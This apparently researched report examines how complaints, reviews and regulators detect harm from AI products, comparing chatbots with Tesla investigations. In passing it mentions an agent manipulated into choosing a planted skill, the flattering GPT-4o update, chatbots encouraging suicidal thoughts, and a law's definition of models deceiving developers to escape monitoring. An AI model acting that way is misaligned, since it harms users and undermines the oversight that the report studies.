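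Most skills have no reviews to warn users. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined 65,175 skills in June and found that 78% had no stars or comments. Yet 85% of the skills whose instructions they could read mentioned sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords. The researchers also lost access to the text of existing comments during the study, so anyone looking there for reports of harm would have lost access too.

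Automatic scanners were not a reliable alternative. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills and compared their judgments with the results of three scanners. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a closer look. These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills, so they may not hold for the whole catalogue. But the scanners also gave conflicting results on more than a third of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

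### When software reads the reviews

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked Silverfort's planted skill and explained that it had the highest score. That score was high largely because of the false downloads, so letting the agent choose did not protect its owner.

AI agents may soon rely on ratings when they spend money. Some agents now have public identities on blockchains, where others can rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined these ratings on Ethereum. Among agents that offered a service and had both suspected fake and other ratings, removing the suspected fakes lowered the median score by 15.9 points. According to *AgentValve* (2026), ratings rarely come with evidence that the rater had used the agent, and a single top rating is typically enough to lift an agent's score above 90. A buyer's agent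 that trusts any agent with a score of at least 90 could therefore pay a fraudster without a person ever looking at the ratings.

Store summaries and shopping assistants create a similar risk for people who choose their own apps. Summaries lean towards fake reviews, according to the working paper on Amazon, and they can also omit rare warnings when every review is honest. For example, a summary that included only themes found in at least 2% of reviews (a hypothetical threshold) would have left out sexual harassment by Replika, which came up in 0.5% of the app's reviews. These complaints peaked at 2.97% of one month's reviews, so a summary limited to that month would have included them.

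Bought praise becomes more dangerous when a summary omits points raised by only a small share of reviews. If five of 100 reviews warn about a product's medical advice, the warnings make up 5% and the summary would include them. If the developer then bought 160 five-star reviews, the warnings would make up only 1.9% of the total, and the summary would omit them.

If a store tells its software to mention every report of injury, however rare, three invented complaints could put a frightening warning at the top of a safe app's page. A better warning would state how many people reported the injury and link to their reviews, so shoppers can judge the reports themselves.

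### Using AI to find fakes and harm reports

Language models can also help fight fake reviews. The Coalition for Trusted Reviews, which includes Amazon, Trustpilot and Tripadvisor, told ABC News that AI offers "an opportunity to push back" against deception. The claim is partly right, though the coalition's members have an interest in reassuring customers.

Models are already good at recognising what a review describes, as the search for harassment complaints about Replika showed, but much worse at judging from the text whether the events happened. An invented account of an overdose can use exactly the same words as a real one, so a better model won't necessarily be able to tell them apart.

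An investigator can often test a review's claim about a chatbot without knowing whether the reviewer is real. If a reviewer reports that a chatbot recommended ten times the normal dose of a medicine, the investigator can ask the chatbot the same question 50 times. If the fault appears, it needs fixing even if a rival invented the complaint. This works less well for harm that developed over months of private conversation, where only the maker has the records.

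Testing every claim would take too much time if fake complaints became common. A rival could generate 1,000 different ones in an afternoon, and at ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about four working weeks. An analyst who investigates after three similar reports could therefore require them to come from three apparently unconnected accounts. The analyst should check reports from new accounts last but not discard them, because a parent who has just discovered a child's conversations with a chatbot may never have written a review before.

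## What happens to a complaint after it is made

The New York officials who searched Yelp for reports of food poisoning worked for a department that could inspect the restaurants. A complaint about an AI product often reaches someone with less power or less reason to investigate. It might go to an app store, the product's maker or a government agency, and what happens next depends heavily on which one receives it.

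### Why a platform might hide a warning

Platforms usually gain from honest reviews, which steer customers from bad products to better ones on the same platform. But a frightening review can put people off the whole platform. *Safety Reviews on Airbnb* (Culotta, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examined 4.8 million guest reviews from five American cities between 2015 and 2019. Only 0.51%, or about 24,500, raised a safety concern. Just over half of those were about the property, such as a faulty lock, and the rest were about the neighbourhood, such as local crime.

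Reading about a danger evidently affects people much less than experiencing it. After an Airbnb property received a safety review, its occupancy fell by about 2.4% if the problem was inside the property and 1.5% if it was in the neighbourhood. But guests who wrote neighbourhood warnings were 60% less likely than similar guests to book another Airbnb stay in the data.

Culotta and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Airbnb treated neighbourhood warnings differently.

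| Policy | Value of Airbnb's bookings | Guests' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the warnings, and guests don't adjust | +0.3% | −1.2% |
| Hide the warnings, and guests assume an average risk | −0.05% | −1.0% |
| Make every guest as wary as those who wrote a warning | −2.7% to −6.0% | +9.6% to +10.3% |
| Remove properties that have received warnings | −1.5% to −2.9% | −1.2% to −5.0% |

Hiding the warnings would earn Airbnb slightly more money, but only if guests didn't allow for the missing information. Publicising them would cost it much more than hiding them would earn. The company therefore has little reason to delete safety reviews and even less to draw attention to them. The large benefit to guests shown in the third row is less certain, because it assumes that the people who wrote warnings judged the danger correctly. They may have overestimated it if they had just had a fright.

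In December 2019, Airbnb announced that it might remove review content about circumstances entirely outside a host's control. Culotta and colleagues found no sign that Airbnb strictly enforced this policy against guests' warnings about unsafe neighbourhoods. The policy was defensible, since hosts can't reduce local crime and the warnings were more common in low-income and minority neighbourhoods. But the warnings also matched official crime figures most closely in those neighbourhoods.

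App stores have similar incentives. Apple and Google lose little if a bad review sends a customer from one companion app to another, because they can earn commission on either. They could lose more if the review made the customer wary of all companion apps. A complaint about a language model that dozens of apps use could put customers off many apps at once, because it applies to every app built on that model and the apps' developers can't fix the problem themselves.

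### A report that Apple closed

In July 2025, the security researcher Hussein Saleh told Apple about iPhone apps that stole Facebook accounts. The case is unusually well documented and involves the store that many people use to get AI apps, though these apps weren't AI products. Developers submitted harmless-looking tools, then remotely changed them into copies of Meta Ads Manager, which businesses use to run ads. When Saleh logged in to one with a test Facebook account, the advertising account linked to it disappeared within hours.

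Saleh sent Apple samples of the software, recordings and captured network traffic. Apple removed the apps one by one. But its Product Security team closed the report, saying that malicious apps were outside its scope and that a separate team dealt with repeat offenders, according to a 9to5Mac article quoted in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026).

Sixteen months after the original report, *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) described 19 new copies that had appeared within 12 days. Apple had sold ads that put two of them above Meta's real app, in the top advertising position for the search "ads manager". Saleh published his findings on 1 December 2026, and Apple removed all 19 apps the next day.

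Publicity clearly sped up Apple's response, although Apple had also removed the apps in the original report. Its bigger failure was to treat each app as a separate problem and let the same scheme return. In October 2026, Apple made its rule against hidden features more prominent and threatened to close the accounts of developers who broke it. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Heer (2026) doubts that this is much of a deterrent, because each fake app seemed to come from a different developer account.

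An ordinary user would have had less chance of getting a response than Saleh, who could prove how the apps worked. A victim might know only that a Facebook account had disappeared. A store that wants to stop repeat offenders therefore needs someone to connect reports about different apps, including reports that reach the wrong team.

### Flags that only the maker sees

Google Play requires generative AI apps to let users flag offensive material directly to the developer. Under the policy, developers should use these reports to improve their filters and moderation. They don't have to reply to users, publish the number of flags or pass serious ones to Google, so an app could satisfy the rule by sending reports to an inbox that is rarely checked.

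Companies publish very little about what happens after a user flags an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic release figures on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material, but neither seems to publish how many answers users flagged as dangerous, how many of those flags a person read, or how long it took to fix the faults. Producing such figures is possible, since the European Union's Digital Services Act already makes many online platforms publish the number of notices they receive about illegal content and the median time they take to act.

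In September 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how it had handled a wave of complaints. Three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

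Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests clearly showed it. The company said its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent as feedback.

The complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different servers. Some people saw obvious errors while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, but it could then fix them for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

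Anthropic's experience is good evidence that users can be better than a company's tests at detecting obvious faults, such as broken code or stray Thai characters, but not that they would notice slightly worse medical advice.

### What the FTC did with complaints about chatbots

People can complain to the FTC if the maker doesn't resolve their problem, but few do. The technology news site Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT in 2025 and found that the agency had received 93, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Some complaints described a worsening mental illness, and others were about scams or difficulty cancelling a subscription. FedScoop later obtained about 200 complaints covering several AI companies, including xAI and Anthropic.

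In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots and how they monitored them for harm to young people. There is little sign that these complaints prompted the order. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI. Individual complaints may have influenced the decision out of public view, but a lawsuit with a long record of conversations was much harder to ignore.

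Organised groups can also complain to the FTC. In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the agency to halt new commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models, according to Fortune (2023). That July, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and had requested its records of complaints about false or harmful statements. The agency didn't halt the releases, and it isn't clear from the reports whether the group's complaint prompted the investigation.

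### From drivers' complaints to investigations

Drivers have a better-developed route for complaints about automated driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects them through a standard questionnaire. It has opened several investigations of Tesla's driving software, and the evidence that prompted them varied widely. The table gives the latest figures in the agency's opening or closing reports, not the final number of incidents.

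| Alleged fault | Complaints or petitions to NHTSA | Crashes identified | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking for no reason | 1,182 | 0 | Closed the investigation in June 2026 |
| Running red lights and entering the wrong lane | 44 | 14 | Opened an investigation in October 2025 |
| Failing to cope with poor visibility | 0 | 9, including one death | Moved to a more detailed engineering analysis |
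| Speeding in school zones | 1 petition | 0 | Opened a review in October 2026 |

Drivers could hardly miss the sudden braking. Teslas using cruise control or more advanced driving software typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, though the road ahead was clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Tesla released software updates that February and March to reduce the problem, and by 2025 the agency was recording only 19 incidents a year.

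When the investigation ended, the agency had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 for every complaint in the public file (NHTSA, 2026). Some of Tesla's reports may have been repeats, since the closing document also has a count of 3,547 unique vehicles. Complaints had risen around media coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation, so their number did not reliably show how often the cars braked.

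The agency closed the case because it had found no crashes and considered the danger low, though it said closing it didn't mean that no defect existed. The investigation had taken more than four years, but Tesla had changed the software within weeks of its opening, so drivers benefited long before it ended. The records don't show whether Tesla acted because of the complaints, the investigation or its own data.

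NHTSA started its investigation of traffic violations with fewer complaints. It had 44, plus 14 crash and media reports, for almost 2.9 million cars (NHTSA, 2025). They mostly described two kinds of mistake, and several concerned the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The agency worked with the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the fault there might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction.

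There were more complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in all, but they covered many unrelated problems and were fewer per user. Even if only a fifth of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, Tesla owners complained about traffic violations at more than 20 times the rate that American users complained to the FTC about ChatGPT for any reason. This comparison is rough, because the periods differ and driving through a red light is more alarming than most chatbot errors.

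Complaints still missed the fault with the worst known consequences. In the poor-visibility investigation, NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and no complaints from drivers. The agency learned of the crashes from the company, the press and a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. By contrast, more than a thousand complaints about sudden braking involved no crash. Ranking the two faults by number of complaints would have put sudden braking ahead of the fault linked to a fatal crash.

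People outside the car can also prompt a review. In September 2026, someone asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis were speeding through active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the request (NHTSA, 2026). A parent at the school gate would notice speeding that a passenger might not, so a system that collected only customer feedback could easily miss this kind of danger.

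Some petitions are wrong. One filed in June 2023 alleged that an electronic fault could make Teslas accelerate by themselves and asked for a recall of about 2.2 million cars. NHTSA found no evidence that the alleged flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*) and considered driver error the likely cause (Faisal, 2026, *US Rejects Petition to Recall 2.2 Million Teslas Over Sudden-Acceleration Claims*).

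The agency rejected that petition in December 2026, although US law requires it to decide within 120 days. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may believe that the car malfunctioned, just as a chatbot user may misremember a question. Investigators need a record of what happened to tell such mistakes from real faults, and this can take years even with a well-organised system.

### What a chatbot complaint lacks

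Four features make drivers' complaints easier to use than complaints about chatbots:

- **A standard form.** Complaints with the same details, such as the date, speed and location, are easy to compare. A one-star review might say only that an app is dangerous.
- **An identified product.** A 17-character vehicle identification number lets the manufacturer find the car and its software version. A chatbot can change several times a month without its name changing, and users often don't know which version answered them.
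- **Staff who investigate.** The agency has engineers who look for patterns and question the manufacturer. The FTC's lawyers and investigators deal with everything from identity theft to false advertising.
- **Power over the product.** The agency can demand company records and order a recall. The FTC can investigate companies and take them to court, and its settlement with Everalbum made the company delete its models. But it has no routine procedure for recalling a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

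The first two would be fairly easy to copy. A chatbot could give each conversation a reference number that records the model version, its settings and the date. A user who reported a harmful answer to a regulator could include the number, and investigators could ask the maker for that conversation without searching through everyone else's.

People could also see what happened to their complaints. NHTSA publishes a list of the 44 complaints behind the traffic investigation, with reference numbers anyone can use to look up each complaint. Gizmodo and FedScoop had to make public records requests to read complaints about chatbots.

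### Reporting AI incidents in California

California's portal for reporting AI incidents exists because of SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that has a narrow definition of what counts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury.
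- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

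An incident in which a chatbot encouraged one teenager's suicidal thoughts probably wouldn't qualify, however serious the harm. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which may exclude many companion apps. The reporting form has to include a question about why the incident qualifies, which a bereaved parent could struggle to answer.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The public can't see any of these reports. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

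These limits make sense for a law about catastrophes, since publishing the details of a stolen model could help criminals. But someone whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine still needs another place to report it.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products follow the rules, whether or not they are a customer. This right has applied since August 2026. Authorities must take complaints into account, but they don't have to investigate each one.

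A complaint must allege a breach of the Act, not just a harm. A chatbot's wrong answer about a cough might not breach the Act, even if it delays treatment. A woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her has a clearer case, because an amendment agreed in 2026 banned "nudifier" apps from 2 December. She may still need to find out which app her colleague used.

The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It also gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for enforcing the Act for certain AI systems from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

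The systems that the AI Office oversees include those whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes several exceptions. The AI Office would therefore normally be responsible for ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually be responsible for a small companion app that runs on another company's model. Users may not know whose model an app uses, so authorities will have to forward misdirected complaints for the process to work.

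The Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents themselves within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and widespread harm. But the amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The incident-reporting rule probably won't have much practical effect before those dates.

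Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The office can inspect systems it oversees, remotely and on site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In principle, this gives it something like the road agency's ability to check a complaint against a company's records. It has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

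### Public databases of AI incidents

Incident databases let people who can't get a response elsewhere record a failure. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone and groups articles about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news.

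A developer planning a therapy chatbot can use these databases to look up how similar products have failed, and a regulator can check whether a problem has occurred in other countries. But the databases rely heavily on published reports, so a user's bad experience is unlikely to appear in them if it never reached the press.

The databases can't be used to demand a company's records or make it change a product. They work best as a shared list of known failures, which helps investigators but doesn't replace them.

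### Looking for harm in the logs

AI makers can search their usage logs for problems instead of waiting for complaints. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses AI to summarise conversations, remove private details and group similar conversations. The company can then look for worrying patterns, including ones nobody had thought to search for. Much of the evidence about users who liked Claude's potentially harmful answers also came from log analysis, and those users were unlikely to report the answers themselves.

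OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week, compared with 93 complaints of every kind to the FTC in a year. Many of these people were probably already in crisis, and some may have found ChatGPT helpful, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people it harmed. But it gives the company an idea of how many vulnerable people depend on its answers.

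Companies can even use logs to find some harms to people who never used the product. The maker of an image generator can check whether people are using it to undress women in photographs, though the women may not know. Logs contain much less information about what happened after a conversation ended, and makers of models that people run on their own computers may have no logs to search.

The main drawback is that the maker decides what to look for, how to measure it and whether to publish the result. A company might search carefully for signs of suicide risk but never check whether its chatbot makes lonely people more isolated. Outsiders usually can't test the company's estimates, and the company has a financial reason not to look too hard for problems that would be expensive to fix.

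Regulators can reduce this problem by using complaints to decide which logs to demand. In December 2025, after complaints about traffic violations had reached 62, NHTSA (2025) ordered Tesla to provide its own complaint counts, the miles driven with the software engaged, and vehicle logs and videos of incidents. It also requested a timeline of each crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) moved one deadline from 19 January to 23 February.

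If a regulator with similar powers over chatbots received five reports of the same wrong dose, it could ask the maker how often users had asked about that medicine and how often the answer was wrong. The regulator could then estimate the error rate, including errors nobody had noticed. The maker could remove users' identities before handing over the conversations, because the regulator wouldn't need to know who had asked.
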